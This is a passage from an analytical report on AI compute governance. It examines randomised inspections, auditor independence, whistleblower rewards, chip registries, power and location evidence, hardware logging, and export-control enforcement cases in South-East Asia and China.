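An authority also needs its own list of whom to audit. About 30% of the plants in the Gujarat sample filed no audit in a typical year, whichever rules applied to them, and the researchers think the dirtiest plants were especially likely not to file one.

### Inspection as a game

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, compares audits and reviews of compute logs with tax audits, which look for violations after they have happened. Compute auditors, like tax authorities, cannot audit everyone, so they have to choose whom to visit and when, knowing that people will adapt to any pattern they can see.

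If an inspector visits each data centre every January, a provider that wants to hide a 100-day run can start it in February and finish in mid-May, leaving more than seven months to alter or delete the records. Visiting providers in rotation has the same flaw, because a provider that has just been inspected knows it is safe until its next turn.

Game theorists describe inspection as a game with no stable pair of fixed choices. If the inspector always comes, the provider obeys, so the inspector could save money by not coming. But if the inspector never comes, the provider cheats, and inspections become worthwhile again. The game is stable only when both sides choose at random, with probabilities that the other side cannot exploit.

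The deterrence condition determines how likely an inspection has to be. With the earlier figures of a $50 million gain and a $500 million penalty, and if a visit always reveals a hidden run, the provider does equally well by cheating or obeying when the probability of inspection is 10%. If a visit reveals only half of all hidden runs, that probability has to be 20%.

How often the provider cheats depends on the inspector's costs. If a visit costs $2 million and an undiscovered breach does $200 million of harm, a visit is worth making only when the chance of a breach is at least 1%. In this version of the game, the provider therefore cheats 1% of the time. Doubling the penalty to $1 billion lets the inspector visit half as often, but the provider still cheats 1% of the time because the penalty doesn't change when a visit is worthwhile.

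The authority can do better by committing to an inspection rate in advance. If the law fixes the probability of inspection at 11%, the expected penalty is $55 million and the provider has no reason to cheat. But inspectors will then find nothing year after year, and a finance ministry may conclude that it is wasting $2 million on each visit. The law should therefore set both the inspection rate and its funding, so that the authority cannot quietly reduce them. The 20% rate in Gujarat was a public commitment of this kind.

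The timing of inspections matters as much as their frequency. An authority could draw lots every month, giving each data centre a 10% chance of a visit regardless of when the last one took place. That averages 1.2 visits a year, slightly more than the January schedule, but a 100-day run would span about three draws and have a 27% chance of being inspected. A penalty of about $185 million would then cancel the $50 million gain. Larger sites, where hiding a run is worth more, need a higher probability of inspection. Inspectors should also make extra visits to check jobs that an algorithm has flagged, but some visits should go to unflagged jobs, because otherwise a customer who learns the algorithm's rules will be safe from inspection.

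Random visits depend on secrecy. If an official sells the list of next month's visits, the buyers can predict them, so the authority should draw the names as late as possible and tell few people.

### Why big companies leak

Even a well-paid auditor sees only the records the provider keeps, but the employees who hid the run know what they did. Research on taxes suggests that such a secret is much harder to keep when more employees know it. In *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, the economists Kleven, Kreiner and Saez examine why employers report wages honestly when they could agree with their employees to understate them and share the saved tax. They argue that a large firm needs accurate books to run its business, and many employees know what is in them. Any one of those employees can report the arrangement after a quarrel, a dismissal or an attack of conscience. A family firm with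 three employees can keep such a secret much more easily.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a Danish experiment that shows how much more people can evade tax when no third party reports their income. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. People evaded tax on well under 1% of the income that an employer, bank or other third party had reported, but on about 40% of the income that only they reported. The following year, letters threatening an audit led people to declare more self-reported income but had little effect on third-party-reported income, where there was little evasion to correct.

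This is encouraging for oversight through compute providers, which are also third parties. But most of the third parties in the Danish system had no reason to lie. A bank gains nothing by understating a customer's interest, whereas a cloud company that reports a run may lose a contract worth tens of millions of dollars.

The effect of numbers is easy to calculate. Suppose each insider has a 2% chance of reporting the secret at some point, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.98 multiplied by itself once for each person:

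| People who know | Chance that the secret survives |
|---|---|
| 12 | 78% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 200 | 1.8% |

This result depends mostly on the assumption that insiders decide independently whether to report. Fear breaks that assumption because the same threat silences everybody at once. Suppose half of all companies frighten their staff enough to cut each insider's chance of reporting to 0.2%, while in the other half it is 3.8%. The average is still 2%, but a secret among 200 people now survives in about 34% of companies instead of 1.8%, and almost all of those are companies that frighten their staff. Loyalty has the same effect when colleagues own shares in the company or believe they are in a race their country must win.

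The other problem is that few people may know enough to report a violation. Hundreds of people at a data centre may see that a hall full of chips is busy, but perhaps a dozen know that the work is an unreported training run, and a careful company will keep that number low. People who know also don't always report it, as the joking email between two TD Bank managers showed.

### Protecting and paying the insider

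The law can raise that 2%, most obviously by forbidding retaliation. The AI laws of the three American states differ considerably on this. Illinois enacted SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It bars developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP from punishing or gagging "covered employees" who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act to the authorities or to a superior. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to directors every quarter, except any director the report accuses. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that covered employees in California can sue over retaliation themselves and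 recover their lawyers' fees.

The new Illinois Act offers limited protection to employees who know about hidden compute. It covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. That excludes a billing clerk who notices 50 million chip-hours without a matching report, as well as everyone at a cloud company that trains no frontier models itself. These employees would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. The new Act also sets no fine for retaliation and creates no right for individuals to sue. The clause meant to keep employees' reports out of public-records requests mistakenly refers to section 30 instead of section 20, which contains the whistleblower rules.

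Protection only reduces what an insider loses by reporting, while a reward can leave the insider better off. An engineer might earn $300,000 a year and expect that reporting the company will cost five years' pay, or $1.5 million, because no one else in a small industry will hire a known informer. If the law pays informers 10% of the fine, a $500 million fine yields $50 million. With a 5% chance that the tip leads to that fine, the expected reward is $2.5 million, so the engineer comes out $1 million ahead on average. The company would have to pay a dozen such people at least $12 million in total to keep them quiet, which is more than the $10 million side payment in the earlier example of a customer buying a provider's silence.

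Rewards of this kind depend on large fines. Illinois caps its fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a 10% share would be at most $300,000. The Illinois Act doesn't give whistleblowers a share anyway, and the money goes to a fund run by the state's attorney general.

The usual objection to whistleblower rewards is that they attract false accusations from people hoping to get rich. Paying only after the authority has collected a fine removes most of that incentive, though investigators still have to read the bad tips. An insider might also delay reporting a breach so that it grows, along with the fine and the reward. The law can discourage this by reducing the reward for anyone who delayed.

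The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of large penalties. In April 2025 Senators Rounds and Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would set up a similar programme for violations of chip export controls. Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, from May 2025, would protect AI companies' staff from retaliation but not pay them. Like the Remote Access Security Act, both bills will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends. The chip bill would do more than Grassley's to enforce the November 2026 remote-access rule, because it would reward a data-centre employee for reporting a hidden Chinese tenant.

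### Leniency for the first to confess

A company can also inform on its partner. American competition authorities have long offered immunity from prosecution to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, and nothing comparable to those that confess later. The same offer could give a colluding compute provider and its customer each a reason to confess first, since each holds enough evidence to convict the other.

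Suppose a cloud provider and its customer are colluding, and each would pay a $500 million penalty if caught. Confessing first would spare the provider the penalty, but it would have to give up the $50 million it gained. At a 10% chance of detection, staying silent also costs an expected $50 million, so confessing offers no advantage. Then an auditor asks for the customer's ownership records, and the provider raises its estimate of the chance of detection to 40%. Silence now costs an expected $200 million, while confessing first still costs $50 million. The customer can do the same calculation, and each knows that the other may already be talking to the authority.

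The example also shows that leniency works poorly alone, because the companies have no reason to rush to confess until an audit or a tip makes detection likely. It also works poorly when the two companies have a common owner or one holds a large stake in the other, since the one that confesses damages its own investment. A developer that trains on its own chips has no other company to report, so leniency has to be offered to individuals. The manager who falsified the records can then escape punishment by confessing before the colleague who ordered it does.

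### Three audit schemes from 2026

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but it may ban copying and require the review to take place on its premises.

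Compared with Gujarat, these terms look much more like the system that failed than the one that replaced it:

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The developer |
| Fee | Whatever the two agree | Fixed, later tied to accuracy | Whatever the two agree, but not tied to the result |
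| Independent repeat checks | None | 20% of readings | None |
| Longest time with one client | Three years | New draw each year | No limit |

The ban on payment by results is an improvement over letting auditors sell clean reports, but it leaves their main incentive, winning next year's contract, in place. A developer can pay an honest auditor in full and then hire someone else. The Act requires the auditor to list conflicts of interest and sign the report, so a false report would carry the signer's name. However, the Act's fines apply to developers, not auditors.

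The audit's scope is also narrow. The auditor checks whether the developer published and followed its safety framework and issued the required reports on its models. The Act does not require the auditor to add up the developer's compute or look for undeclared training runs. The developer then redacts and publishes the auditor's report, and the state is entitled to the redacted version.

California's AB 1405 regulates the auditors instead. It became law on 9 September 2026 under the title "auditors: registration", according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version would have enrolled AI auditors with a state agency and set minimum standards for any AI audit that state law requires, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). A register can help build the missing profession, and it gives the state a way to remove auditors. But Gujarat's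 experience suggests that a register alone may not do much. Auditors there already needed a certificate and could lose it, yet they falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The threat of removal does little to deter false reports unless somebody checks the auditor's work by repeating it.

The weakest of the three is the voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Its signatories include Google, Meta and xAI, which operate large data centres, so it applies to some compute providers as well as developers. But it is not legally enforceable, and a company that hires a lenient auditor risks only embarrassment.

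Illinois could adopt much of the Gujarat design with modest amendments. The Act already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering it. The state could add the auditors' fees to that charge, assign auditors from a register like California's, and pay a second team to repeat part of their work. Few developers exceed the revenue threshold, so the total cost would be small, and the hardest part would be finding the second team.

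## Records that do not depend on the provider's word

To catch a provider that falsifies its usage logs, an authority needs evidence from another source, such as the chip seller, the electricity company, the customer or the hardware. Most of this evidence shows how many chips exist, where they are or how heavily they are used, and only indirectly whether anyone has trained a model.

### What happened when China automated its air monitors

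*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) studies a case in which China's central government introduced automatic air pollution monitors. Until then, the local officials it was judging had controlled the readings in their cities, and clean air reflected well on them.

Cities switched to the new monitors on different days. The economists made 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after a switch. Changing the monitors would not change the air, so a sudden jump would suggest that the earlier readings were wrong. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. On that estimate, the old readings had captured only about 74% of the pollution that the new ones did. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests that the old figures had misled residents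 about the risk.

Automation changed both the instruments and who controlled them, so part of the jump could reflect honest measurement error. But under-reporting was greater in cities with dirtier air, where officials had more to hide, which fits concealment better than error.

A power meter that sends its readings straight to a regulator could do something similar for a data centre. But China's central government had authority over both the monitors and the officials, while a regulator checking a data centre abroad may have authority over neither. The monitors also measured pollution directly, whereas a power meter measures training only through the electricity that training uses.

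### Sales reports and chip registries

Companies that sell chips and servers know what they shipped and to whom, and a November 2026 rule requires some of them to report it. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. American-owned recipients are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports under section 743.10.

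The report is due on the first business day of the following month. According to the National Law Review, it must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An authority can multiply quantity by TPP to find how much capacity each owner received. Morrison Foerster notes that the exporter, re-exporter or transferor files the report, so the data centre does not usually write its own record. A seller could still falsify the report, but it would have to explain why the report differs from its invoices and the chipmaker's books.

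These reports cover a small part of the market. A sale to a Norwegian company in Oslo does not require one, nor does a sale inside the United States. The National Law Review's list also does not include serial numbers, so the Bureau could learn that 2,000 H100s went to a site in Malaysia but could not tell from the report whether a chip found in another country was one of them.

A sales record also covers hardware only up to delivery. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Bloomberg found Nvidia's Blackwell hardware, the generation after the H100, at a data centre in Shanghai. The server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia. Gigabyte's record may have been accurate, and it helped to trace the servers once they were found, but it did not show that they had moved.

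A chip registry would fill that gap by giving each chip a unique identity and recording every change of owner or location until the chip is destroyed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware-related methods of oversight on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative. It rates registries as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. Registering chips when they are made should be fairly easy, since fewer than two dozen factories could make the more advanced chips (below 14 nanometres) in 2023.

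Later entries are less reliable because they depend on the owners, and a company that sells chips secretly will not register the sale. Someone could also move an identity label from one chip to another. Ansari describes research into using tiny manufacturing differences as a chip's fingerprint, but the method's security and feasibility still need work. Customs data are already available and can reveal suspicious flows through intermediary countries, though they can't identify individual chips.

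A registry would show who owns how much computing power. Companies and armed forces would want to keep that secret, and an oppressive government could misuse it. But the records are of little use if the authority that has to act can't see them. Malaysia's trade minister told parliament that his officials were struggling to enforce the American rules because they lacked records of who had bought the chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia had asked Washington for the importers' names.

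### How exact must the accounts be?

An authority can compare the number of chips delivered with the number that owners declare. Suppose that sellers have delivered 100,000 H100s to a country, where data centres declare 92,000 in service and have documents showing that they retired 3,000:

100,000 − 92,000 − 3,000 = 5,000 unexplained

At 989 trillion operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation, those 5,000 chips perform about 2 × 10^18 operations per second. In about 59 days, they could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Records that account for 95% of the chips could therefore still miss a training run of that size.

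| Unexplained chips | Share of deliveries | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 59 days | 1.6 years |
| 2,000 | 2% | 146 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 1% | 293 days | 8 years |
| 500 | 0.5% | 585 days | 16 years |

Seferis and Fist allow a developer 18 months to complete a hidden run. To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP in that time, the authority would have to account for all but about 530 of the chips. To rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP, it could leave about 5,300 unaccounted for.

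These limits are numbers of chips, so the gap they allow is a smaller percentage of a larger total. A gap of 530 is about 0.5% of 100,000 chips but less than 0.003% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A worldwide count will never be that exact, so the method is more useful for a single country, owner or site, where an inspector can ask about a specific shortfall.

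A shortfall may also have an innocent explanation. If the country receives 30,000 chips a year and takes two months to install them, 5,000 will be in warehouses at any given time. The accounts therefore need an entry for chips in storage, backed by a physical count.

A more serious problem is that the accounts can balance and still be false. Suppose the owners have secretly sold the 5,000 chips but still declare them in service, for a total of 97,000. If the authority asks to see 100 chips, chosen at random from the declared serial numbers, it has a 99.5% chance of picking at least one that is gone. To have a 95% chance of catching a shortfall of only 500, it would have to check about 580 chips. This works only if the inspector chooses the chips and the owner cannot bring in substitutes before the visit, so the authority needs a registry of serial numbers as well as a total.

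### Electricity and satellite images

A hidden cluster still needs electricity. If each H100, with its share of the server and cooling equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the 5,000 missing chips would draw seven megawatts and use nearly ten gigawatt-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP. If the electricity company's records show that a site used only two gigawatt-hours in that period, nobody trained a model with that much compute there on H100s. The calculation has to allow for newer chips, which perform more operations with the same energy.

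Electricity records are much weaker evidence that training did take place. Ansari points out that they cannot by themselves distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often they would raise a false alarm. Seven megawatts might stand out at an address with no declared data centre, but on a campus drawing 130 megawatts it could be hard to distinguish from seasonal variation in cooling. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a seventeenth of the EU threshold, and drew an average of only about 150 kilowatts.

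Data centres already have electricity meters, and the company that reads them normally gains nothing by helping a customer hide a training run. But a state-owned supplier might do so if ordered to, and a site that generates its own power may have no outside supplier to ask. Monthly totals reveal little about a customer's work. Readings every few seconds make it easier to tell training from other computing, but the added detail also reveals more that the customer may want to keep private.

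Satellite images show construction, cooling equipment and power lines, and infrared images show heat. A government can collect them without permission from the country concerned. They can show that a large building exists and is in use, but not which chips it contains or who is renting them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. The images would also be of little help if training were spread across many small sites, as in Rahman's scenario.

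### What customers declare and pay

The compute records the EU AI Act requires of developers would be more useful if they also listed each provider and the chip-hours bought from it. An authority could then compare these records with the providers' reports and find any customer that a provider had left out, as long as the customer reported honestly.

Payments leave a record even when a developer has declared nothing. The run by 5,000 H100s would take about seven million chip-hours, or about $14 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A company usually wants to record such an expense because doing so reduces its taxable profit. At the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%, leaving it out would add about $2.9 million to a profitable company's tax bill. A tax authority could compare the cloud bills that customers deduct with the income that providers declare.

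Two colluding companies can defeat a comparison of their payment records by both recording the payment as something else. Payments also don't show whether the customer trained a model or served one to users, and a developer that owns its data centres has no cloud bill. Company accounts and tax returns already exist, but using them for this check would require tax officials to share confidential data with the AI regulator, including the prices that competing providers charge.

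### Checking where a chip is

Signal delay can show that a chip is within a certain distance of a known place. A trusted computer there, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time taken sets a maximum distance. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away.

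A slow reply is harder to interpret, because network congestion delays replies just as distance does. Several landmarks can narrow down the area but will not identify the building. The check also depends on the chip's key staying secret, since anyone who extracted it could answer in the chip's place. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a system with several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

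Location checks help against smuggling but not against remote access. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the chips stay where the seller sent them, so a regulator enforcing the November rule would still need to identify the customer.

Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds specialise in renting out AI chips. According to the press release, customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products for the Bureau's audits. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025, and it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The company will also continue to check chips at customers' sites after delivery.

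The announcement does not explain how the tool locates chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses communication delays and telemetry, the operating data that servers send out automatically. If that is correct, Ansari's April 2026 rating of delay-based location checks as "near-term" is out of date for some chips. But 100,000 chips is probably only about 1% of the world's AI computing capacity. The requirement also applies to only one type of company, and leaves out both American providers' foreign sites and businesses that run chips for their own use.

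Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty for providers that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A headline in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* refers to a report that cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Losing that status could hurt a provider commercially, but a company that plans to divert chips may accept the loss.

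The requirement is also a company policy, which Nvidia can change. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called on the Commerce Department to explore location verification, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Cotton (2025). Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to track their advanced chips and notify the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. A legal duty would matter because Nvidia may lose a customer each time it reports a suspicion. An authority would also need to compare the chips in Fleet Intelligence with the serial numbers of the chips sold to each provider, because a provider could otherwise leave some out.

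### Signed usage logs

A chip could also log how many operations it performs and sign the log with a secret key built in at the factory. A provider could withhold the log but could not change it without invalidating the signature. If the authority had a registry of chips, it would notice which logs were missing.

Part of the technology is already on sale. The H100 has a key of this kind and can prove that it is running approved firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, which is called attestation. The chip also has counters for its operations, memory use and data traffic. But Nvidia designed those counters to find faults, and they are accessible through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a log that an owner may want to falsify. Ansari also found that the chip's protections for confidential computing did not yet cover jobs that use several chips,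 and a frontier run uses thousands.

Ansari compares this approach with two designs for new hardware. One spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, which gives many backups but leaves each one exposed to physical attack. The other uses a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor all the data going in and out. That is easier to protect, but everything depends on one component, and nobody has published a measurement of how much it would slow the chip down.

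No working prototype of a secure meter exists. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and deploying it widely enough would take another four years. If work had begun when the review came out in April 2026, such meters would not be widespread before late 2031. Even then, the log would prove only how many operations a chip had performed. An authority would need evidence about the software or the finished model to establish what the operations were for.

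The owner of a data centre physically holds the chips, which is a serious security problem. A specialised state laboratory might open a chip and alter its circuits. Ansari argues that such an attack would be too expensive to repeat on thousands of chips, and worries more about a government inserting a hidden weakness into a whole production run. On this view, the meter doesn't have to be impossible to defeat, as long as cheating costs a company more than obeying and a government can't cheat without leaving traces that an inspector can find. That seems a reasonable standard for reporting, where an investigation can follow, but it is less adequate for a cap, because the training will already have happened by the time the traces are found.

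### Licences that expire

A time-limited operating licence is a digital permit for a chip. If it expires, the chip slows down or stops. To renew it, the owner might have to submit the latest usage log or prove the chip's location. The licence proves little by itself, but it gives the owner a reason to keep producing this evidence.

In one version Ansari describes, a chip with an expired licence would run at 1% of its normal speed. The 5,000 missing H100s would then take about 16 years, instead of 59 days, to perform 10^25 FLOP. Intel has already sold processors with features that customers unlock by paying, but Ansari judges that secure licensing in AI chips requires more research and development. Adding it to new chips would also not affect those already in use.

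Nvidia opposes any way of disabling its chips remotely, saying that they "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, since foreign customers would hesitate to buy chips that the US government could turn off, but the security objection is still a good one. An attacker could steal the keys used to issue licences and keep prohibited chips running, or block renewals and shut down lawful businesses.

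The political objection may be harder to meet. The country that issues the licences would have power over computing everywhere else. Ansari mentions proposals to require the consent of several governments, but no one has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

### Combining the evidence

Baker and colleagues propose using several sources of evidence at once, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to defeat the others. Their RAND working paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and has not been formally peer-reviewed. It concerns agreements between governments on the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, roughly the scale of the missing 5,000.

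An authority has to check that the computing a developer declares happened as described, and it has to establish that there was no undeclared computing in either known or hidden data centres. Even an accurate log of a declared run does not help the authority find a hidden data centre.

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification:

- security features inside the chips, such as those needed for signed logs
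- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

A secure computer that both governments trust would rerun samples of the declared work to check that they produce the claimed results. Meters in the sensor layer would show whether the declared jobs account for all the power the data centre consumed. It is hard to know, however, how much computing that power could have supported. If a developer claims that its training ran at 30% utilisation when the chips could have reached 40%, a quarter of the possible work is unaccounted for. The gap might be ordinary inefficiency or an undeclared job. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation as an unsolved research problem.

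They argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, but they expect the chip and device layers to be open to evasion until research progresses substantially. The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner, although their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. The layers are only "largely" independent. A government that frightens staff into silence can weaken both whistleblowing and interviews, and a compromised supplier could affect both the chips and the devices that monitor them.

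Ansari reaches a similar conclusion about readiness by a different route. Among the 20 methods, those that would help most with a treaty tend to be the least developed. The table separates what an authority could use at the end of 2026 from what somebody still has to build:

| Record | Available now | Still to build |
|---|---|---|
| Sales reports | Monthly reports on some shipments to five countries | Reports on all large shipments, with serial numbers |
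| Chip registry | Sellers' own records | A shared register that follows each chip until its destruction |
| Electricity and satellites | Site meters and images of large sites | Tested error rates for identifying AI training |
| Customers' filings | Company accounts and compute records under EU law | Routine matching with providers' reports |
| Location checks | Nvidia's tool, on a small share of chips | Wide coverage and strong protection against tampering |
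| Signed usage logs | Attestation and unsecured counters on some chips | A secure count across a whole cluster |
| Expiring licences | Paid feature-locking on some Intel processors | Secure licences in AI chips |

With the records in the middle column, an authority could already look for missing chips and large undeclared sites. Proving what a known data centre had computed would be much harder, and would still require the provider's logs or an insider. Waiting for better hardware is also risky. Ansari warns that governments can impose these designs only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and China is investing heavily to end that concentration.

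## When the host government does not enforce the rule

Evidence of a hidden run or a missing chip matters only if someone with legal power acts on it. For a foreign data centre, that is normally the host government, meaning the national or local authority where the centre is located.

Some host governments have no rule to enforce. An operator that rents American chips to a Chinese company may break US export law without breaking any local law. Other governments have a law but no inspectors, or no records showing which sites to inspect. A government with inspectors, records and a law may still choose not to enforce it because data centres bring investment, tax revenue and jobs. The national government may also want the rule enforced while a mayor or provincial governor protects the company.

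These failures look alike from abroad, since in each case chips go missing or serve prohibited customers and nobody is punished, but they need different remedies. The threat of trade sanctions may persuade a government that profits from the business to enforce the rule, but it will not provide trained inspectors to a government that has none.

### Lawful renting and alleged smuggling in South-East Asia

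Much of the activity in South-East Asia that looks like unenforced rule-breaking was legal, or at least the companies had good reason to think so. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that export rules did not cover rented computing power, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Pak (2026), in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, quotes the consultant Paul Triolo as saying that companies in the region could legally buy advanced chips and then rent them to Chinese firms.

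The clearest example is in Indonesia. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the telecoms company Indosat had bought 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips (about 2,300 chips) for a data centre in Jakarta. The customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that wanted to train models for finance and healthcare. The newspaper presented the arrangement as legal under the rules at the time. INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with US export controls.

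Those 32 racks have about 83 million TPP in total, based on the National Law Review's figure of 2,592,000 TPP per rack. That is nearly seven times the limit in the November 2026 remote-access rule. At 40% utilisation, they could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 56 days. If INF Tech still uses them on that scale, the remote-access rule requires a US licence by 17 February 2027 for the service to continue. Under the Bureau's disputed reading of its older rule, the arrangement could have been unlawful from the start if INF Tech was using more than half of the data centre's compute. But nobody has suggested that the deal broke Indonesian law, so Indonesian officials had nothing to enforce.

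Other cases rest on allegations. According to NDTV Profit, the US government has accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, and the company reportedly also sought access in Europe. Even if the accusation is true, Moonshot may have been renting the chips lawfully at the time. NDTV Profit also cites a JPMorgan report that the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8% to 22% in the years after US controls began. However, a billing address does not show where the chips went, and Nvidia stopped publishing the figure in July 2025.

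The allegations about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, are more serious because they concern chips that may have physically gone to China. The US investigation began in 2024, and Commerce officials asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to Raj in *Explained*. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list a month later. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions* repeats Bloomberg's figure of at least $4.6 billion for the Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported between 2023 and November 2025.

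The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's decision. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company anything subject to US export rules, and the Bureau will normally refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the Bureau cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Singapore is examining whether the company broke local laws, according to Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China*, and Malaysia is investigating its local unit.

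Singapore has also used its ordinary criminal law. In February 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Other host governments could do the same, even without a law on AI chips.

| Case | What happened | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| INF Tech in Indonesia | Rented about 2,300 chips in Jakarta | Apparently lawful when agreed; now needs a US licence if it continues above the limit |
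| Moonshot AI | Accused of remote use of Nvidia chips | Not proven, and possibly lawful at the time |
| Megaspeed | Blacklisted over the risk of diversion | Under investigation; the company denies wrongdoing |
| Three men in Singapore | Accused of misleading server suppliers | Charged with fraud under Singapore law |

None of these cases is a proven breach of US export law, but they show that chips reached Chinese users through the region on a large scale. In the best-documented case, the main obstacle to stopping this was the law itself rather than lax inspection.

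### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

China has tried a more drastic measure than any of these countries, a national ban on one kind of computing, Bitcoin mining. Miners run specialised machines that make enormous numbers of guesses to try to earn new coins, which uses a lot of electricity. In May 2021 the central government announced a crackdown, and over the following weeks several provinces closed mines and cut off their power. In September national agencies banned new mines and told local governments to phase out the rest. China's government has unusual power over its electricity supply and local officials, so the ban was more likely to work there than it would be in most countries.

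The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had about 46% of the world's Bitcoin mining in April 2021 and 34% in June. Its estimated share dropped to zero in July and August, then jumped to about 22% in September. In January 2022 it was still about 21%, second only to the United States.

Cambridge obtained these figures from a few mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. The pools reported where their members' computers appeared to be, based on internet addresses, and the researchers assumed that miners outside these pools were distributed in the same way. The participating pools handled a minority of the world's mining, and some had Chinese roots, which may have inflated China's share. Miners can also hide their location by routing their connection through another country. Cambridge warned that this probably exaggerated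 the figures for Germany and Ireland.

The zero figures for those two months are almost certainly wrong, since an industry of that size could not close completely and then recover in a few weeks. Cambridge thought it more likely that many miners had kept mining in secret behind foreign internet addresses and later became less careful about hiding. If so, the later figures could also be too low. World mining had grown by January 2022, so the amount of mining in China had fallen less than China's share had. Reuters reported in November 2025 that mining was reviving in China, citing an industry estimate that the country had 14% of the world total.

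The ban still closed the biggest open operations and drove much of the industry abroad within months. But a substantial minority apparently survived, and the case of Xiao Yi shows one way mining could continue against national policy.

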